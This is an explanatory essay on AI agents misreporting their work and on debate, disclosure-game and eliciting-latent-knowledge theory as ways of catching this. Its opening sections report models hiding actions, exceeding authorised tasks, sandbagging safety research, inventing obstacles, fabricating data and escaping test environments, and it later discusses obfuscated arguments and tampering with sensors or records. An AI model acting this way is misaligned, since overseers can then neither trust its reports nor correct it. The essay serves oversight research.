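In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described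 a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting it push past obstacles.

The press accounts do not describe individual tests. But the testers must have had another record of what the model did to know that its account was wrong, and a critic with the same record could have used it to challenge that account. If the model left out an action, the critic can easily point to the line of the log that records it. If the model claimed an action it never took, the critic has to show that the action is missing from the log, and the judge has to trust that the log is complete. Inspecting the result may then be easier, as with the empty CUDA folder.

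OpenAI's researchers also found that during AI safety work, GPT-6 Astra (released in September) sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes their account. The researchers noticed the pattern themselves, after OpenAI's automated monitors had failed to flag it as misaligned. They then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as AI capabilities work. It met about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work.

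A person who reads that an agent is stuck sees only the stated obstacle. A critic could rerun the failed step, or quote an earlier point in the log where the agent abandoned a working solution. The researchers also found that agents added unnecessary preliminary steps, which a critic would have more trouble exposing because whether a step is necessary is a matter of judgment. The gap between 10% and 16% appears only across many tasks, so a critic could not detect it from a single log.

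The critic would not need to prove that the model meant to deceive. In most sessions, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says there is no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. His simpler explanation is that the model judged the tasks suspicious but avoided refusing them openly.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A critic that can read the reasoning behind an omission may still miss it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning.

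### Signs of improvement, and who checked them

Anthropic's results look better. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* summarises that model's system card as showing a considerable improvement in honesty, especially when the model works as an agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that its September model scored the best so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had also extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, situations based on real incidents, and impossible tasks, which are particularly useful here because any report of success must be false.

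An audit score doesn't show what a user would have missed in a particular case, or whether a critic could have proved it. METR's (2026) outside evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release doesn't show this either, because it concentrated on whether the model could speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, which is a much broader judgment than whether the model reports its work accurately.

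### Which failures come to light

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, contains six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. The published cases are a selection, and OpenAI's models handle an enormous number of tasks, so the six reports establish that such behaviour happens but not how often.

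The way developers search for misbehaviour also affects what they find. OpenAI has used AI judges to look for it in ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood deteriorated. This is a sensible way to find failures that annoy users, but it can miss false claims that users believe, such as a claim that CUDA installed correctly. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about agents that escaped their restricted test environments. OpenAI learned of the escapes largely because the agents were trying to announce that they had finished their tasks, and an agent with another motive might not have revealed its escape.

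A fall in reported failures could therefore mean that models have become more honest or better at hiding their failures. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, and said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from the company's previous rating of "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that disclosures of recent incidents had made the company less certain.

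Outside evaluators also have incomplete information. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it could not use evaluations that require access to a model's private reasoning. METR had that access for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

Explaining why a model misreported its work is even harder. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour came partly from its greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and has seen stronger effects when instructions emphasise persistence. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company has yet to find the root cause of that model's behaviour and plans further reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Whoever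 assigns that reward will need to know what the model did.

Training on partial observations could have contributed to any of these cases, but a misleading report alone is not enough to show that it did. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with evaluators who see only its reports and once with evaluators who see the full record. The closest result so far is Wen and colleagues' comparison of flawed and accurate rewards, which used far smaller models than these.

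## What debate can prove when the judge can check a single step

In several of the cases above, a critic could have settled the question with one piece of evidence, such as an input on which a program fails or the line of a script that assigns the answer. Theorists have tried to determine more generally which questions two opposing debaters can always reduce to a single step that the judge can check. They use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

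### From a false total to one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The right answer is 18, but one debater, Alice, claims 19, and the other, Bob, disputes it. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 64. Alice must therefore say how many of her 19 primes are in each half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that count the same way.

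| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 51 is prime, 52 is not |

The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to the total she is defending, so at least one of them is always wrong and Bob can pick it. If she had answered 18 and divided it correctly each time, every choice by Bob would have led to a true claim.

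Six divisions are enough for 64 numbers, and each doubling of the range adds one more. A range of 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, takes 300 divisions.

An amount of work is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the problems that a judge can solve alone with polynomial work. The class NP contains those for which the judge can check a supplied solution with polynomial work. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying two proposed factors is quick. Irving and colleagues place RLHF at the level of NP, because the evaluator only has to recognise a good answer.

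A debate adds replies. If Alice makes one statement *x* and Bob answers with *y*, Alice can be sure of winning a debate about question *q* when

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Here *H* is the judge's rule, which gives 1 for a verdict in Alice's favour. The formula is true when Alice can make a statement that the judge will accept no matter how Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in the class PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

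PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Besides counting primes, it includes playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps if its state stays small enough to write down. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to solve every problem in the class.

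The prime-counting debate also relies on two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is optimal play, which partly means that Bob always knows which half is wrong. For numbers of 300 binary digits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps to give him the true counts. The second is that Bob gains whatever Alice loses, which gives him a reason to object, whereas two debaters with a shared reward could have agreed on 19.

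The verdict then depended on the judge getting the last step right. Many people would think at a glance that 51 is prime, and a judge who made that mistake would have rewarded the false total. Finally, the judge had all the information needed to check the last step, because anyone can work out whether 51 is prime from the number alone. A judge who is told "the folder was empty" can't work out from those words whether it was.

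### Less work for the honest debater

A theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power has little relevance to systems that anyone could train. If the honest side needs exponential work to find the right reply, a dishonest opponent may win because the honest side never finds it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a problem that takes *T* steps to solve, one of these protocols requires work proportional to about *T* log *T*, so arguing for the right answer takes little more work than finding it. The judge also needs little computation, as the name "doubly efficient" suggests.

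The debate protocols represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. The debaters use their training to predict what a person would say, but when the judge's side queries the oracle, a real person has to answer. Only the judge's queries take human time, and their number stays constant however long the computation gets.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a language model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Paying an expert to read every draft during training would be far too expensive. In their scheme, the debaters argue over where the reasoning behind a draft goes wrong, and the expert reads the same number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

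The black box is also a theoretical reason to have a second debater. Complexity theorists had already shown that a weak verifier can check the work of one powerful but untrusted computer. Those results apply to computations with a precise mathematical definition, but the main ones are false for computations that consult a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restore efficient checking by having two debaters compete. They also allow for people who answer the same question differently on different days. The honest side must then win with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin, and taking the majority verdict over repeated debates makes the result more reliable.

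For the judge to need to check only a single step, the debaters must be able to write out their full reasoning in steps that a careful person could check given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this can be infeasible. An AI system may reach its answer by a short computation that people can't follow, while a version they could follow is far too long for the system to produce.

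### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

One of their proofs shows how few bits the judge can need to read. Any yes-or-no computation on a fixed number of input bits can be represented as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's answer, which takes log₂ *s* bits for a circuit of *s* gates, and then three more bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The total is 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates and 33 for about a billion.

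They also show that the problems a judge can decide with a number of queries proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a limited amount of advice for each input length, and it covers everything that debate can decide efficiently. The judge cannot manage with many fewer queries, because a judge who makes *ℓ* queries can reach only about 2^*ℓ* different places. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge therefore needs at least log₂ *n* queries. Letting the judge choose queries at random does not help for PSPACE problems.

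This is a striking result, but bits don't measure human effort. The judge in the proof knows the layout of the circuit and never misreads a gate, while a person checking one step of a software task may first need an hour to learn what the step means. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, and Alice's list can be as long as the computation itself. The judge can also read the input bits directly, so the verdict never depends on a debater's claims about them.

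In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) obtained a less favourable result by restricting what debaters may say. In their "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The debaters know every value, while the judge knows only how likely the possible values are. Each debater answers with a number, then they take turns revealing features, and the judge updates correctly on what they reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. The judge can verify one feature per debate, which is enough to deter lies about features because the opponent can say which one to test.

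A debate is truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to the right answer. This holds whenever there are at least as many rounds as features on which the answer depends, because either debater can then reveal all of them without the other's cooperation. With fewer rounds, debate can fail badly. Suppose the question is whether the number of failed tests out of ten is odd, and each test was as likely to pass as to fail. In a nine-round debate, an honest debater can reveal only nine results if the opponent spends every turn on irrelevant features, and a judge who knows nine results still puts the probability at 50%. Both debaters therefore do best to answer "50%", although the correct answer is either 0% or 100%.

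The same question would be easy under the rules of the prime-counting debate. Alice would claim a total number of failures and divide it between the first five tests and the last five, and a few more divisions would narrow the dispute to a single test. Feature debate doesn't allow these intermediate claims, so the judge has to collect all the evidence personally. Debates are short when the debaters can make claims about large amounts of evidence and risk losing if any part of a claim is false.

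### Cross-examination

People tried this kind of debate before language models could do it. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had human experts argue about physics puzzles in front of human judges (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate.

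Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered away from the weak part of their case. The team therefore made debaters break their arguments into short claims and focus each round on one disputed claim, much as Alice and Bob do with ranges of numbers.

This exposed another problem, because a dishonest debater could change what a term meant depending on which claim was attacked. In a question about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, the conclusion would follow, but the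 iceberg doesn't displace more water. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest one had little space to explain the trick.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a claim, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. In the iceberg debate, Bob would ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy always gives the same answer, Bob attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, Bob quotes the contradiction to the judge. The judge spends time on the questioning only if a debater quotes it.

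The human debaters could not be saved and copied, so they used substitutes, such as going back to an earlier round when an answer came as a surprise. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they give no success rate. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long but can still be checked in small pieces. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

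### Errors that neither debater can find

Cross-examination helps Bob establish what Alice means, but he still has to know which step is wrong. Barnes found how hard this can be when she played both sides of a debate about two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water would squirt further from one pipe than from the other. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she could not find the faulty step.

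In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could deliberately make what they named obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the argument fails.

Barnes and colleagues give a counting example, shown here with small numbers. The range is so large that the debaters can count exactly only within small intervals and must estimate the rest. The debaters happen to know the true total, and Alice claims eight too many. She splits the range in half and divides the excess evenly, so each half is four too high, which is well within the error of anybody's estimate. After three divisions, each interval is one too high. From then on, only one half of a disputed interval is wrong, and Bob has to guess which.

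| Divisions | Intervals | Wrong intervals | Chance that Bob ends on a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8 | 0.0008% |

Checking intervals at random doesn't solve the problem, because the judge would need to check about 85 of the 1,024 intervals, or about 87,000 of the million steps, to have an even chance of finding a wrong interval.

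The same trick works in other subjects. To defend a false conclusion *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". One of these must be false, but Bob doesn't know which. If she splits both claims in a similar way, she has four, each equally likely to be the one false claim. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

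A judge who distrusts every argument of this shape will also distrust honest arguments about hard questions, which are long too and can fail from a single error. Barnes and Christiano built partial trees for two honest physics arguments, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. A dishonest debater can object that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and an honest debater makes the same objection to an obfuscated argument. If the judge accepts this objection without proof, honest arguments lose, but if the judge rejects it, obfuscated arguments win.

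Sometimes other evidence can help the judge decide between the debaters. Barnes and Christiano imagine a dispute about RSA-2048, a very large number used as a cryptography challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Alice argues that it has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this case to defeat debate, because Bob may be able to persuade the judge that errors in his short proof that the number is not prime would be much easier to find than its factors. They saw no such difference in physics, where an expert may distrust an argument because of experience with hundreds of similar problems. A judge cannot check that experience step by step.

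The researchers constructed obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. This evidence comes from worked examples built by a small group, who did not measure how often other experts would miss the flaws. But a training process would search for winning arguments far more persistently than a few people could, so even occasional success is worrying.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can essentially only establish what that power is enough to verify. This corresponds to the complexity class MA, in which one side writes out a whole proof of polynomial length and a checker who may use randomness verifies it. Arguments that hold up despite many errors are also safe, because a bad one would need so many errors that random checks would find some. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have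 no supporting argument that is short or robust enough. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit because Alice has to write out every step, so Bob can check them all.

### Prover-estimator debate

If Bob cannot find the flaw, the rules could stop asking him to. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the debaters different jobs:

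1. Alice, the prover, states an answer. Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those. He can also say how they are related, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
3. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one and she has correctly predicted whether the previous one was too high or too low.
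4. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she disputes, and the process repeats for that sub-claim.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. Alice's reward is the difference between the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's probability, with a plus sign if she called his figure too low and a minus sign if she called it too high.

In the original game, Bob had to choose which sub-claim to attack. Now Alice has to show where Bob's probabilities are wrong, so Bob wins if neither of them can find the flaw.

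The four-claim argument for *F* shows why. Bob knows that *F* is false but not which claim fails, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. This is consistent with his view that *F* is false, so Alice earns nothing from step 3. She then disputes one of the four and says that 75% is too low. If the claim is true, which happens three times in four, she gains 0.25, and otherwise she loses 0.75. Her average gain is

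$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0$$

If she says that 75% is too high, her average reward is also zero. She would have received a small reward for admitting at the start that *F* is false, because step 1 rewards her for an answer that agrees with Bob's estimate.

If Alice knew which claim was false, she could do better by disputing a true one, gaining 0.25 every time. Bob therefore has to give probabilities that Alice cannot beat on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can do this with limited extra computation.

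### Stability, and what the proof leaves open

An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob could attack a good argument by expressing a little doubt about every part. If an argument has 600 steps that must all be right, Bob can cast serious doubt on the conclusion by claiming a 1 in 600 chance of error in each step. Alice gains little by disputing any single estimate, because each is almost right.

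Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. The 600-step argument has *ρ* = 600. The claim that most studies support a drug, when 400 out of 600 do, is much more stable. Overturning it takes errors in about 100 of the 400 favourable studies, so Bob has to claim a 25% chance of error in each, which gives *ρ* = 4. Doubts this large are much easier to expose.

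Only honest arguments need to be stable. Bob can still beat Alice on average when she defends a false answer with an unstable argument. She also loses if she has a true answer but only an unstable argument for it, so the protocol rejects some truths to avoid accepting falsehoods. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, because one wrong step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the mathematical parts of an argument. In their example of code review, Alice has to supply enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them.

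An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one sub-claim is, given others). The July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each sub-claim taken separately.

Training on this game could still take many debates and a lot of computation. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) when the argument is *d* levels deep, and a useful training signal takes on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000 debates. The older game would take about 100,000 if each claim had ten sub-claims and Bob picked one at random each time. But the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* sub-claims, which is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about a billion for ten. This is an upper limit, and estimators that need less computation may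 exist, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

The proof also does not provide a way to find Bob. It builds him through a series of corrections that each require knowing the true answers, so nobody could run that procedure on a hard question. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good estimator. The guarantee concerns average rewards across many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim only to mitigate the problem of obfuscated arguments, and regard their protocol as one possible component of a wider safety case.

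### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Each of these protocols ends with something the judge can check. In the CUDA debate, it was the listing of one folder. If the agent had deleted that listing, more rounds of argument would not have recovered it, and the judge would have been left with two conflicting statements.

The theorems' assumptions exclude cases where the judge cannot observe what the AI did. In the query-complexity model, the judge can read any bit of the input. Kovařík and Carey's judge can test any feature. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' oracle may include a sensor reading or a search result, but by definition it answers correctly, or at least does so more often than not. In prover-estimator debate, Alice supplies the evidence that the judge examines in the last round. A person can tell whether a log line indicates success, but may be unable to tell whether Alice made it up.

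The theorem for prover-estimator debate assumes that all parties have the same input, and in the proof, Bob's computation can query Alice's strategy as often as it needs to. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a private record that only Alice can read. Bob could still estimate the chance that such a record shows a failure, but Alice would know the answer and could exploit every error in his estimate. Whether debaters would disclose what only they know is a separate question about incentives.

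Sometimes a new observation can replace the lost one. The user mainly wants to know whether CUDA works now, so the judge does not need the deleted listing if the critic can try to start the CUDA compiler while the judge watches. That test would not show whether the agent had hidden an error during the installation, and a later repair would make a dishonest report look accurate.

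## When rival debaters reveal hidden facts, and when they cannot

Whether a debater will disclose something only it knows depends on what it gains by doing so. Economists have studied this question since about 1980, using models of salesmen, managers and politicians. These models show when a party with private information will share it with a decision-maker, and when adding an opponent changes the outcome.

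### What a seller's silence reveals

In the basic model, from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman with no opponent has several pieces of data about a product, and a buyer decides how much of it to buy. The salesman's commission grows with the sale. He may withhold data or describe it vaguely, but he cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration.

Suppose a laptop has a quality score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the salesman holds a certificate that proves the score. If no salesman showed a certificate, buyers would assume an average score of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would gain by showing theirs. Silence would then mean a score of 1, 2 or 3. These average 2, so a salesman with a 3 would show his certificate as well, and the same reasoning then applies to a 2. In the end only salesmen with a 1 stay silent, and buyers know that silence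 means a 1.

Milgrom proves that a salesman in this position discloses everything relevant, as long as the buyer always acts on what a report implies. He calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable.

The proof assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, which is a strong assumption in the CUDA example. A user who reasoned like the buyer would treat every log that doesn't mention CUDA as a hidden failure and value it at −5. A logged error is worth −4, so the agent would do best to log its errors, and nobody would need a critic. But an agent that sensibly stopped after installing the driver would leave the same log, and no line in it would prove that the agent never tried to install CUDA. The user would value its work at −5 when it is worth 1.

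Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the available facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A judge who has time to read only part of a long log is in much the same position. If an agent has run 200 tests and the judge can look at only ten, the agent can show ten passes, and the judge learns almost nothing about the other 190.

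An opponent helps a great deal here. Suppose a critic who has seen every result chooses the ten tests instead. If the critic shows two failures and eight passes, the judge can conclude that only two tests failed, because the critic would have gained by showing a third failure.

### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, provided that the decision-maker can verify it. They found that a strategically sophisticated decision-maker who knows enough about the subject and the parties' preferences may not need competition, because they can draw the right conclusion from one party's silence. Competition can make up for a decision-maker's lack of sophistication or knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed,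 though it is not generally enough. Debate is meant to create that opposition by giving the debaters a zero-sum reward.

Opposed interests do not help the judge if the debaters can only make assertions. Suppose neither debater can prove anything about the CUDA installation. The agent is rewarded when the judge believes that CUDA works, so it will claim this whether or not it is true. The critic will always claim the opposite. The judge hears the same two statements either way and learns nothing from them. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and have studied them since a 1982 paper by Crawford and Sobel. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener partly want the same thing, but each debater wants to win whatever the truth is.

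However, the debaters may not need to prove much. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied informed speakers who take turns sending messages to an uninformed decision-maker and can prove only some of their claims. They looked for rules that would lead the decision-maker to the full truth even when the decision-maker has very little information about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the decision-maker knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, surprisingly little proof is enough. Their earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, lists trials, lobbying and political debates among the situations they have in mind.

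An agent might admit that CUDA failed but blame a full disk. Nobody can prove the real cause, but the critic can disprove this one with a reading of free disk space that shows the disk was half empty. If the critic can disprove every false explanation, and the judge accepts any explanation the critic fails to disprove, the judge will accept only the true one, even though nobody has proved it.

Taken together, these models suggest that rivalry will bring out a hidden fact when:

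1. at least one debater knows the fact;
2. that debater gains by revealing it;
3. the judge can verify it;
4. the judge understands what it means for the verdict.

### A critic for the CUDA agent

Lang and colleagues do not include a critic in their model, so this reference does its own calculation of how good a critic must be before the agent no longer gains from hiding errors. The calculation uses their example with a 50% chance that CUDA installs, a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, and a user who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a log with no CUDA message hides a failure. The user is now the judge and, as in the original model, doesn't learn how the agent usually behaves. The critic proves a hidden failure with probability *d* and never convinces the judge of a false accusation.

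The judge still values honest logging at 3.5, because it leaves the critic nothing to expose. The judge values hiding at 11 when CUDA works. When CUDA fails, the critic may prove it, and the judge then values the work at its true −5. If the critic doesn't prove the failure, it stays silent, and the rating depends on how the judge interprets that silence.

A judge who ignores the critic's silence still values the log at −2. On average, hiding then looks worth

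$$0.5 \times 11 + 0.5\,[\,d(-5) + (1-d)(-2)\,] = 4.5 - 1.5d$$

This is less than 3.5 only when *d* is greater than 2/3.

A more careful judge would reason that a good critic would probably have spoken up if there had been a failure to expose. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden failure after the critic has stayed silent is

$$q = \frac{0.5(1-d)}{0.5(1-d) + 0.5} = \frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

The judge now values the silent log at 1 − 6*q*, and hiding looks worth

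$$0.5 \times 11 + 0.5\,[\,-5d + (1-d)(1-6q)\,] = 3.5 + \frac{4-5d}{2(2-d)}$$

The last fraction is negative only when *d* is greater than 4/5, so the critic has to prove more than 80% of hidden failures before honest logging is the better choice.

| Share of hidden failures the critic proves | Hiding looks worth, if the judge ignores silence | Chance of a hidden failure after silence | Silent log looks worth, if the judge updates | Hiding looks worth, if the judge updates |
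|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.50 | 50% | −2.0 | 4.50 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 33% | −1.0 | 4.00 |
| 67% | 3.50 | 25% | −0.5 | 3.75 |
| 80% | 3.30 | 17% | 0.0 | 3.50 |
| 90% | 3.15 | 9% | 0.5 | 3.27 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 0% | 1.0 | 3.00 |

The critic has to prove a larger share of hidden failures when the judge is careful, because a careful judge takes the critic's silence as evidence that nothing went wrong. The better the critic, the more the judge trusts an unchallenged log, so each failure the critic doesn't challenge gets a higher rating. The effect is larger for judges who start out suspicious. If the judge initially thinks there is an 80% chance of a hidden failure, the critic has to prove only 1/6 of hidden failures when the judge ignores silence, but half when the judge updates on it.

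Overrating the critic makes hiding failures look more worthwhile. Suppose the critic proves 60% of hidden failures but the judge believes it proves 90%. Hiding then looks worth about 4.1, compared with 3.9 if the judge knew the true figure and 3.6 if the judge ignored the critic's silence.

Judges should still take some reassurance from a critic's silence, because doing so also protects agents that have nothing to hide. In the version where CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, a user who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure pushes the agent to attempt the installation when it should stop after the driver. A critic cannot change this if the judge ignores its silence. If the judge updates on that silence, a critic that proves more than about 84% of hidden failures makes stopping look better than trying, and the agent makes the right choice.

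### How a critic changes what the agent attempts

*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) shows that a critic can affect what an agent tries to do, as well as what it reports. In the model, an agent picks a project, and an observer forms a belief about its outcome. The agent and the critic each have some chance of obtaining proof of the outcome, which they can show or withhold. The agent wants the observer to think well of the outcome, and the critic wants the observer to think badly of it. The observer doesn't see which project the agent chose, but draws correct inferences from silence.

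Their first example has no challenger. One project is certain to yield 4, and the other yields 0 or 6 with equal chance, so it is worth 3 on average. If the observer expects the safe project, an agent who secretly picks the gamble can reveal a 6 if it has proof, and can hide a 0 by staying quiet, since the observer will still assume a 4. With a 50% chance of obtaining proof, the gamble gives the agent an average rating of 4.5. The observer will come to expect this, so the agent still picks the gamble but its average rating falls to 3.

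A challenger creates the opposite problem. Suppose the safe project still yields 4, the gamble yields 0 or 10 with equal chance, and only the challenger can obtain proof, half the time. An observer who expects the gamble will respond to silence by estimating the outcome at about 6.7, because the challenger would never reveal a 10. The gamble then earns an average rating of 5, but an agent who secretly picks the safe project averages about 5.3. The agent therefore picks the safe project, which yields 4, even though the gamble yields 5 on average.

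Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the agent takes too much risk when it has better access to proof than the challenger, and too little when the challenger has better access. It makes the best choice when their access is equal. This supports letting both sides in a debate quote from the same command history. If a critic could show the judge an agent's failures but the agent could not show its successes, the agent would learn to avoid useful tasks that might go wrong.

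### Records and sensors that the agent can alter

Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the stored record, but the record itself may be false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the building's many sensors and machines to keep thieves out. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People rate these forecasts, and the system learns to choose actions whose forecasts they would rate highly.

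Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can get the same rating as one that stops the thief.

Now suppose the diamond is gone and a critic tells the judge so. The agent quotes the footage, software confirms that it came from the vault's camera, and the judge sees a diamond on its pedestal. The critic loses despite being right, because the agent's quotation is genuine. The CUDA agent could do something similar by replacing the compiler with a short script that prints a version number, so even a live test would appear to succeed.

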